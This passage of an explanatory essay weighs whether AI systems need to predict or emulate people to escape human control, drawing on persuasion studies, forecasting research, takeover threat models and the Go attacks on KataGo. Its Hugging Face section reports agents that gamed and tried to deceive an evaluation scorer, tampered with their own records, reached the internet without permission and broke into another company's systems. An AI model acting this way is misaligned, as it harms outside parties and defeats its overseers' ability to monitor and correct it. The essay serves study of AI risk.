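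The AI systems' advantage seems to have come mainly from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones. The engineer's company could impose similar limits, but she would still face a persuader as good as a coached debating champion.

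### Does it help to know the person?

None of this required a detailed model of the listener. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested directly whether knowing the listener helps. In it, 19 language models talked to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Some models received personal information, such as the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some cases age, gender and political views as well. On average this added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion, and no method of using the information added more than 1 point. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.29 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive.

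They also tried something close to the method in the engineer's story. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the predictor picked the one it rated highest. This added 2.32 points for open-source models but only 0.63 for leading commercial ones, possibly because the commercial models' replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. The experiment shows that today's statistical version of the method brings only modest gains. It doesn't show what a system with a real copy of a person could do, because the predictor was trained on strangers and chose from about a dozen replies rather than a hundred thousand.

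Across all the models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training went with a gain of only 1.59 points, but models that companies had trained further in their own ways showed no reliable gain from size. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released less than eight months apart, differed by about 3 points, so how a company trains its model can matter more than how large the model is.

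Other studies of personalisation have had mixed results. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. *Tailored Truths* (2025) cites one study in which targeting by demographics was 70% more effective than sending everyone the single best message, and another in which GPT-4's targeted messages worked no better than its general ones. Psychological profiles may be more useful, since *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a study in which appeals tailored to them were significantly more persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised requests raised more money than general ones in one of two experiments, and requests tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than general ones in both. An inaccurate model of the engineer could therefore be worse for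 the system than having none.

These profiles contained far less information than ten years of email would, so a fuller one might make a system more persuasive. But the benefit of knowing more about a person seems to shrink quickly. Park and colleagues' simulations predicted 69.4% of survey answers from whole interviews and 60.4% from demographics. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each interview, the simulations still predicted 67.1%, keeping about three-quarters of the improvement over demographics.

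## How far ahead greater intelligence still helps

A system has to look a few minutes ahead to predict whether an engineer will accept a message. It would have to forecast many people at once, including how they would respond to one another, to counter a company or a government for months. Errors would add up quickly. If a plan needed ten people to act as forecast, and each forecast was independent and 75% accurate, like the best survey simulations, all ten would be right only about 6% of the time.

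A more intelligent system should make fewer errors, but its advantage may depend on how far ahead it has to look.

### Why the advantage might shrink

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that skill at processing information helps less and less as the forecasting horizon grows. They draw a curve in which the error of a forecast rises with the horizon until it levels off at the error of a simple rule of thumb. A sophisticated forecaster can beat a simple one by a wide margin before that point but does no better beyond it, because too little of the future depends on anything either could know. They call the curve a cartoon, so it illustrates their claim but is not evidence for it.

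Barak and Edelman's main comparison is with weather forecasting. Better models and computers have made forecasts much more accurate over the decades, but accuracy still falls sharply with each extra day ahead, and complex models gradually lose their advantage over simple ones. They think economic forecasting follows the same pattern. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. He recommends avoiding questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that nobody can answer, because effort improves forecasts only on the questions in between.

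Barak and Edelman conclude from this that AI systems will be better as engineers than as chief executives. Others can judge what an engineer produces, such as a design for a bridge, but nobody can judge a ten-year company strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm run entirely by AI, and doubt that the second firm would have much of an advantage. They also think it is misleading to compare an AI system that makes long-term plans with unaided people, because people will have powerful AI tools of their own by the time such a system exists.

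Long plans are also hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, a system in training completes a ten-step plan about 35% of the time, but a hundred-step plan only once in about 38,000 attempts. Barak and Edelman note that a chess program can return to an earlier position and try something else, which is impossible in the real world.

Chess also raises a difficulty for Barak and Edelman's comparison. They mention in a footnote that teams of a human and an engine used to beat engines playing alone, but that major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped after engines became much stronger. They presume the human had become superfluous. If the same happened in long-term planning, people with AI tools would keep up only by letting the tools decide. Barak and Edelman would reply that planning is unlike chess because the world is less predictable,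 so this part of their case depends on the curve.

AI Impacts argues that the total advantage from greater intelligence can still be large even if each additional unit helps less than the last. For example, if a planner can see one week further ahead each time its ability grows tenfold, doubling its ability adds only about two days, and a fixed increase adds less as the planner becomes more capable. But a planner a million times more capable than its opponent would still see six weeks further. AI Impacts also points out that finding good rules of thumb is difficult, and a more intelligent system may be better at it even when detailed prediction is impossible.

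### Doctors and chief executives

Barak and Edelman support their argument with Swedish army entrance test scores, which Dal Bó and colleagues matched to men's later occupations. The scores have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
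| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

The leaders earn more than the professionals but have lower scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average. Chief executives of large firms are, on average, only 0.85 standard deviations above the population mean.

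This test is too strict. Doctors average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, so it would also imply that intelligence isn't the key to medicine. The army's scale also stops at 9, which is two standard deviations above the mean, so no occupation could average three.

The figures for chief executives are even evidence for the opposite. Barak and Edelman count a decision as long-horizon if it involves long periods or large numbers of people, and running a large firm involves more people than running a small one. Chief executives' average score rises with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.7, and 6.7 is almost the same as the score for lawyers and judges.

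AI Impacts suggests another explanation for the gap between leaders and professionals, which is that leaders need other qualities too, such as charisma, and few people excel at everything. Suppose a job depends equally on ten unrelated traits, one of them intelligence, and goes to the 1% of people with the highest total. People selected on intelligence alone would average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. People selected on the total would average

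2.67 / √10 ≈ 0.84,

which is almost exactly the figure for chief executives of large firms. An extra point of intelligence would still help them as much as an extra point of anything else. A system ten standard deviations above average in intelligence, and merely average in the other nine traits, would have a higher total than the typical person in the job. The Swedish scores are compatible with this possibility and with Barak and Edelman's, and they come from people whose intelligence varies far less than the argument requires.

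A reader of the essay also questioned how it classifies occupations. Scientists may follow a programme for decades, as when Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

### Limits in formal models

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) asks how far a system could improve its predictions by modifying itself. He represents the system as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior) and updates it as data arrive. Say the system gives the engineer a 10% chance of agreeing, and then reads a friendly email that she would be three times as likely to write if she were going to agree than if she were not. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, so the probability becomes 25%. A more intelligent system with the same prior and the same email could not justify a different answer.

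Benthall identifies four ways to predict better. A system can calculate its updates more accurately, but only until they are exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. A better prior would also help, but a system can't intelligently improve its own, because by definition the prior contains whatever it hasn't learned from data. Finally, it can collect more informative data, but that requires interacting with the world, so progress depends on the environment as well as the system.

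Benthall also shows how growing difficulty could prevent runaway self-improvement. If a system's effort to improve itself grows in proportion to its intelligence and the difficulty stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty also grows in proportion to its intelligence, its intelligence eventually increases at only a steady rate. Benthall acknowledges that this isn't decisive. The model assumes self-modification with fixed hardware and data, and doesn't estimate how far people are from the limits. A system that had read most of what people have written might predict them much better than people do, without improving itself.

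*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi 2023, translated from a 2018 paper) defines a decisive advantage in competition between agents as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by the opponents, which is close to the definition of control used here. Takahashi argues that the computation needed to solve a problem usually grows much faster than the problem's size, so the benefits of extra computing power grow only logarithmically. An agent would therefore need exponential superiority over its opponents to be sure of gaining an advantage by prediction.

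How much an agent gains from more computing power depends on the problem. If the computation needed doubles with each added variable, a thousand times the computing power lets an agent handle about ten more variables. But if it grows with the cube of the number of variables, the same power lets the agent handle ten times as many. Even a small gain may be enough, since a chess player who sees two moves further than her opponent can win most of their games.

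Takahashi assumes that the agents control similar amounts of matter and energy, that each has incomplete information, and that inventions spread until any imbalance disappears. As an exception, Takahashi allows that an agent that gets ahead by luck might use its temporary lead to secure a permanent one before the others catch up.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, puts the limit in the time that experiments take. In his simulation, an agent looks for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. Its intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available instead of choosing at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are useful, each test succeeds with probability

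β + (1 − β) × r.

If half the hypotheses are useful, a superintelligent agent with β = 0.9 succeeds with probability 0.95 and an ordinary one with β = 0.1 succeeds with probability 0.55, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, this ratio approaches 0.9 / 0.1, or 9.

The table shows the average time each agent took to make all the discoveries it could. A digital test takes 1 unit of time and a physical one takes 100. In two scenarios, ten of the most important steps also need approval, so they take 20 times as long in the digital case and 5 times as long in the physical one.

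| Scenario | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Digital tests | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital tests with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical tests | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical tests with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Even the superintelligent agent needs nearly a thousand units of time when the tests are physical. Luuk concludes that approvals slow more intelligent agents disproportionately. In the digital case, approvals make the superintelligent agent take almost five times as long and the ordinary agent 1.6 times as long. But the ordinary agent loses more time, 56 units compared with 41.

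The ceiling of 9 follows from how the model defines intelligence. Nobody has measured ordinary people's β, and if it were 0.001, the ceiling would be 900. The model also assumes that intelligence never makes a test faster or more informative. Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's strongest structural assumption and accepts that better instruments could speed up later tests.

The comparison most relevant to the emulation argument is between digital and physical tests. A system that tested messages on a copy of the engineer instead of on her would move from the slow rows of the table to the fast ones, but building the copy might take years of slow experiments.

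### Whether these arguments prove too much

One reply to arguments from chaos is that they would also rule out human success. These arguments hold that planning requires prediction, and that many systems are chaotic and therefore unpredictable beyond some point, which limits what planning can achieve. This reasoning applies to people as well as AI, yet people build companies that last for decades and plan much better than chimpanzees do in the same chaotic world.

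The argument supports a conclusion about AI alone only if people have already found nearly all the predictable structure worth finding. This is hard to show without implying that human progress is about to stop, and it would require ruling out every way of avoiding chaotic systems or making them more regular, such as the steering methods described earlier.

The reply counts against the claim that chaos prevents AI systems from planning effectively. It counts less against Barak and Edelman, who claim only that AI systems have a small advantage over people with AI tools at long horizons. Their claim does require that people with such tools be close to the limit of what can be predicted at those horizons, and neither they nor their critics have measured how close people are. That uncertainty is no reason to assume that a lot of predictable structure remains. The best available evidence comes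 from comparing AI systems' forecasts with those of skilled people.

### The forecasting record

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a prediction that can be tested against this evidence. They argued that in many fields, some error is unavoidable because events are partly random, and that people already perform close to the lowest possible error. They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

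At first the forecasting results supported them. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that AI systems scored below professional forecasters in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of the gaps was small enough to be due to chance. In February 2026, people were still ahead according to the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026), which projected that AI models would overtake its user community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

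The gap then closed faster. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

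| Test | Human comparison group | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 2026 | Superforecasters, surveyed in 2024 | Mostly the shortest available | Superforecasters 68.9, best AI 68.8 |
| ForecastBench, 2026 | The general public | Mostly the shortest available | Public 62.8, ordinary language models just over 61 |
| Metaculus Cup, spring 2026 | Anyone who entered | One season | People first and second, AI third |
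| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Anyone who entered | Up to four months | AI first, second and fifth |

On ForecastBench, always answering "50%" scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The scores Harford gives in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, a newspaper column on AI forecasting, put both the best AI system and the superforecasters less than two-fifths of the way from 50 to 100.

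Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity on the grounds that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with people who made their forecasts in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. But the objection is reasonable, because the two groups answered different questions and the institute has to adjust statistically for the difference.

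Some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price reflects their combined judgement. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters and found that none reliably beat the market price they were given on these questions. The two that came closest were an AI system and the median superforecaster. This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect if the price were already near the limit. But some market prices do leave room for improvement. The Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the start-up Preseen used the company's AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months of betting. This is one exceptional success, and the developer doesn't expect to repeat it on the same scale.

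Tournaments also involve a lot of luck. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by Scott Alexander, compares the top ten in the spring Cup with interim results from the summer. Only two of the people and two of the AI systems were in the top ten both times, and Preseen's system fell from third place to fortieth. The people who enter also aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares the tournaments to exhibition matches.

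*AI is Not Normal Technology* counts Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions among those that events have falsified or soon will. This is premature for forecasting, because they predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people, and parity is consistent with that. The next year or two will be a better test. Alexander estimated in July that the best AI systems scored about 31 on Metaculus's scale and the professionals 36, with the systems gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the systems would catch up in under six months and be well ahead a year later. If they level off instead, that would be good evidence for a limit near human performance. The persuasion results described earlier are harder to reconcile with their prediction about persuasion, although giving away a few pence of a bonus is only mildly against a person's interests.

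### From short questions to long plans

A four-month tournament can't show whether AI systems forecast better than people over several years. According to the Hindustan Times, good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly, and a forecaster at the start-up Mantic thinks human judgement is still better over such periods. The article also describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Greater skill among people therefore extended the useful horizon fivefold, but this doesn't show that a further increase in skill would do the same.

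A planner also needs to know what would happen if it took a particular action, whereas tournament forecasters only predict whether something will happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the systems were probably still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is now studying the problem with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Unlike oil prices, an opponent may also change its plans if it suspects someone is forecasting them.

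Short forecasts can still be useful over a long period if the planner can correct its course. Suppose two sides compete in a separate contest every week for 51 weeks. If the more capable side has a 60% chance of winning each contest, it has about a 93% chance of winning more than half, without ever looking more than a week ahead. A plan in which every step must succeed is much more likely to fail. With 12 monthly steps and a 90% chance of success at each, it works only 28% of the time. Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest against plans that need every step to succeed, and a capable system would have good reason to prefer plans it can correct along the way.

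The people such a system would be working against can use the same forecasting tools. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. The engineer's company could use a tool like this to estimate what might happen if it approved the connection. Barak and Edelman expect people to have this sort of help. The company would be wise to get it from a system other than the one asking for the connection.

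## Loss-of-control scenarios that need no emulation

People might lose control of AI systems even if no system could ever emulate a person. Arbital's list of properties that could make a system dangerous includes understanding human minds well enough to manipulate people. It also includes devising strategies nobody foresaw and being able to set up factories that copy themselves, neither of which depends on knowing what a particular engineer will do next.

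### Winning without a model of the opponent

Games give the clearest examples of winning without emulation. The chess engine Stockfish doesn't try to predict the person it is playing. For each move it considers, it looks for the opponent's best reply, then its own best answer, and so on, until it reaches positions that it scores with a neural network. It then plays the move that leads to the best score, assuming both sides play their best moves from there.

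Suppose Stockfish has two possible moves. If it plays the quiet move, the opponent's best reply leaves it one pawn ahead. If it plays the risky move, one reply leaves it five pawns ahead and another leaves it three pawns behind. Stockfish plays the quiet move. A copy of the opponent might show that he would miss the strong reply, in which case the risky move would leave Stockfish four pawns better off than the quiet one. Stockfish gives up such gains, which is why it does badly at odds chess, but it needs no information about the opponent.

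Assuming that the opponent will make the best reply also saves computation. Once Stockfish has found the reply that puts it three pawns behind, it can reject the risky move without examining the opponent's other replies. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. If every position offers 35 moves, looking eight moves ahead (four by each side) means examining 35^8, or about 2.3 trillion, positions. Pruning can cut that to about three million if the engine looks at the best moves first.

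In poker the players can't see each other's cards, so a predictable player loses money. Suppose there is $100 in the pot, and a player bets another $100 holding either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. Her opponent can fold, or pay $100 for a chance to win $200. If a third of her bets are bluffs, calling earns him on average

1/3 × $200 − 2/3 × $100 = $0,

the same as folding. He gains nothing by knowing exactly how often she bluffs, and she doesn't need to know anything about him.

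Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, looked for a strategy like this for the whole of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It played a simplified version of the game against itself a huge number of times. After each decision it calculated how much more each alternative would have won, and it gradually shifted toward the actions that would have gained the most overall. In games that the minimax theorem covers, the average of the strategies produced this way approaches one that secures the value of the game. In January 2017, Libratus won about $1.77 million in chips from four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. It used their play only to fix weaknesses in its own strategy. Each night it worked out better responses to the bet sizes they had used most, so that they couldn't keep exploiting the same gaps.

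In 2019, Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker. The minimax guarantee doesn't cover games with more than two players, so nobody had proved that its strategy was safe. When Pluribus looked ahead, it used the same crude model for every opponent, which allowed that they might lean towards folding, calling or raising.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI systems to chess engines in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Stockfish's victories, like Deep Blue's, are easier to predict than its moves. They expect that as AI systems that steer events in the real world get smarter, it will become harder to predict what those systems will do but easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

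But we can predict that Stockfish will win only because we know its goal and know that the starting position gives it a fair chance. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less confident about forecasting AI in general. They consider predicting what AI systems will do a more fundamental problem than alignment, and think it may be unsolvable. If it is, they argue, nobody can predict the results of building an AI system as general as a human mind. That would count equally against confident forecasts of catastrophe and of safety.

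Go provides a counterexample to the simplest version of Yudkowsky and Soares's lesson. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. In the final version of their paper, the program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Yet it was weak at ordinary Go and lost to amateurs, so the two programs' results against people would have predicted the wrong winner. The program got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late.

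The winning program had access to KataGo's network and used it to predict KataGo's moves. So the weaker player had a copy of the stronger one, which was useful mainly for finding the weakness. Once people had seen the method, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games without help from a computer against a program based on KataGo.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others. New attacking programs won 91% of their games against the retrained KataGo, 81% against a version put through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and 78% against one with a different type of network. Each defence helped against known attacks but failed against a new one.

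So even a system that beats all its usual opponents may have weaknesses that a much less capable opponent can exploit. Relying on such weaknesses in a conflict with an AI system would be risky. The attackers played huge numbers of games against a version of KataGo that didn't change, and they could lose without consequence. The developer of a hostile system might be able to test it in the same way beforehand, but people encountering it for the first time would not.

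### Numbers instead of foresight

A guard who rolls a ten-sided die to choose which of ten doors to watch catches a single intruder one time in ten. If ten intruders each take a different door, he catches one, and the other nine get in without needing to know which door he would watch.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an argument of this kind in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) without assuming that any system was cleverer than a capable person. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. If those copies worked together against people, he argued, they could win by force. They could earn or steal money, recruit human helpers, and set themselves up somewhere that people couldn't shut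 them down.

The number of copies depends heavily on the assumptions. The number that can run for a year is

computation used in training / (computation per second for one copy × seconds in a year).

With 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 per second for each copy, this comes to about 320 million copies. With the earlier estimate for Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 operations) and 10^15 per second for each copy, it is only about 16,000. Running copies faster doesn't change the total amount of work, but the work gets done sooner. A system that thought ten times as fast as a person could finish a year's planning in five weeks, before the people opposing it had organized a response.

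None of this requires emulating people, and people would gain little by being unpredictable. The argument depends on whether the copies would cooperate, whether they would share an aim that people oppose, and whether they could find somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky argued only that such a population could win, and treated whether it would try as a separate question.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts questions, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), whether greater intelligence would bring decisive power at all. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge that other people have accumulated and from institutions that let strangers work together. A system somewhat smarter than Bob would get a larger share of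 the same technology, not a better technology of its own. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century, working on it.

Grace adds that clever individuals don't generally rule less clever ones. Elephants don't rule gnats, and people with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty matter too, and an AI system may have none of them. If it belongs to a company, the company receives whatever its work earns. Grace knows of no good reason to expect an agent with more intelligence but fewer resources to overtake one with less intelligence but more resources.

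These points count strongly against takeover by a single brilliant machine, but less against takeover by Karnofsky's population, because a hundred million cooperating copies are more like a society than like Alice. Grace's best guess is that AI systems would be better than people both at absorbing accumulated knowledge and at coordinating. She therefore treats the amount of AI work as an open empirical question. AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. The risk depends on how much of that work the systems would direct towards gaining power rather than towards the tasks people gave them.

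Grace also asks how much room there is to outperform people. Even the best possible fork, for example, would be little better than the ones people already use. But she acknowledges that an agent in a contest only needs to be better than its opponent. A company that sets prices slightly better than its rivals can take most of their customers, even if its prices are far from the best possible. Grace concludes that the danger is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see why anyone would consider it overwhelmingly likely.

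### Handing over control

Karnofsky's scenario is a conflict, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without one. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems come to do most of the work, that need shrinks. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is often true of governments funded by oil revenue.

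Each step can make sense to the person who takes it. The engineer's company might let an AI system handle routine connection requests because it is faster and makes fewer mistakes. Competitors do the same, so the company lets the system handle harder cases too. A few years later the engineer still has to sign every approval, but she no longer knows enough about the network to question one, so the system gets its connection without having to persuade her.

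The effects also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can lobby for laws that make it easier, and people with less economic influence find it harder to resist those laws. In this account, no AI system needs to want power or even have bad goals. Coin tosses and secret plans would not help, because nobody is trying to beat people by predicting them.

Grace observes that the usual argument for AI catastrophe would seem to apply to corporations too. They pursue goals that differ from most people's and achieve things no individual could, but they haven't destroyed the world. One possible explanation, which Grace mentions, is that corporations are made of people, who can rein them in to some extent. This restraint would weaken in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. An employee can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and a company with few employees has few people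 who could do either.

The argument is weak in assuming that people would fail to stop the process while they still could. They would have years to notice it, and would begin with all the votes and all the property. Grace's point about ownership also suggests that control might pass to the people who own AI systems rather than to the systems. That would be bad for everyone else, but it is a different problem from AI systems taking control. However, an owner could then delegate her own decisions to AI for the same reasons her company did.

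### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. The attack is a good test of how much harm AI systems can do with little ability to foresee what people will do, though it wasn't an attempt to take power. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a staff member from Redwood Research, another research organisation.

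To test how well its models could exploit known software flaws, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone on its own task. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them found they could leave one another messages on a shared server. These agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

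The table lists the agents' actions alongside those of the people responsible for stopping them. The dates come from METR's report and OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | The agents | The defenders |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave one another messages, and some reach the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI notices some of this |
| 26 June – 4 July | Agents take control of the shared server | On 27 June an alert goes off, and staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
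| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents makes the server unavailable | OpenAI replaces the server and resumes testing |
| 8–10 July | New agents set up another message board and reach the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents take part in the attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | Agents break into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack |

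Much of the agents' success came from their numbers, speed and coordination, as in Karnofsky's argument. After first getting into Hugging Face's systems, agents took under 13 hours to gain administrative control over several groups of its computers. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Some agents assigned work to others, and some ran experiments to help the rest even though doing so would probably ruin their own chances of passing the test. METR also noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense alone, and suggests this was because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, their similarity helped them understand one another rather than people.

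Their coordination was far from perfect. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another wrongly predicted when a wave of computer restarts would happen and, based on that prediction, persuaded others to hurry their plans.

The agents were also badly wrong about the test. Within hours, they had worked out answers that would have passed, but they didn't rely on them because they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents spent days trying to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 gave interest in the scorer as a reason. If the agents had been able to predict their evaluators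 accurately, they could have submitted their answers and would have had little reason to attack anyone.

METR looked for signs that the agents had modelled the people defending the systems. It found that they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but in a way it calls "fairly myopic", dealing with whatever would block their next step. Reasoning about avoiding human attention was rare and weak. The clearest examples were simple, such as giving harmful files a harmless description or choosing a stolen account because it looked more established. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with the record of their own work, but in the cases METR saw, the aim was to fool the scorer rather than people.

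The agents also made little use of persuasion. One asked the others whether it should email a researcher to request access to a private dataset, and dropped the idea after another objected that this would be manipulating a real person. A persuasive email would be the obvious use for a model of someone's mind, but the agents carried on with the break-in without sending one. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things", and was cautiously mapping out what it could do.

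The evidence has gaps. The records were so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR can't rule out that their analysis was misleading. An agent could also plan around people without writing its reasoning down. But METR reviewed the records of nearly all the agents that used the main message board during those days and found nothing resembling the system in the emulation argument.

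The defenders lost because they didn't act on warnings in time, not because the agents had foreseen their moves. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes this its main point, and OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. When OpenAI restarted testing on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

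According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained the attack before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. It did this by noticing what had changed and closing off access, as in the closed-loop control described earlier, without predicting what the agents would do. It was also lucky that many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at once early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

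People disagree about how much we can infer about the future from the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stresses that the models were running with reduced safeguards, and that the one mainly responsible was an internal research model. OpenAI's technical report adds that the company had trained this model to be persistent and collaborative, and never meant to release it. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. The agents had no plan to keep any power they gained, so the incident is weak evidence that AI systems will try to take over, but it is stronger evidence that a system can escape its developer's control without understanding the developer very well.

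### Designing for a perfect predictor

It can still make sense to design a system as if it could predict everything. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (Arbital, 2016), Yudkowsky asks developers to imagine that their system suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would then do something terrible, they have written a program that only ignorance or weakness keeps from harming them. Yudkowsky thinks they should treat this as a bug, even if they are sure the system will never become that powerful.

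He compares it to finding that a rocket's engines would explode if four planets lined up. Even if no such alignment was due for a century, NASA's engineers would see that something was wrong with the program and fix it, since the same fault might show up in some other way.

The test changes what counts as a safeguard. A pause button works only if programmers have time to press it, so Yudkowsky would rather have a system that detects when it has gained a new ability and pauses itself until someone approves. A list of forbidden actions works only if the programmers have thought of everything dangerous, whereas a list of permitted actions doesn't become less safe when the system discovers a new option. Barriers such as cutting a computer off from outside signals are worth having, but only as a backup in case the design fails.

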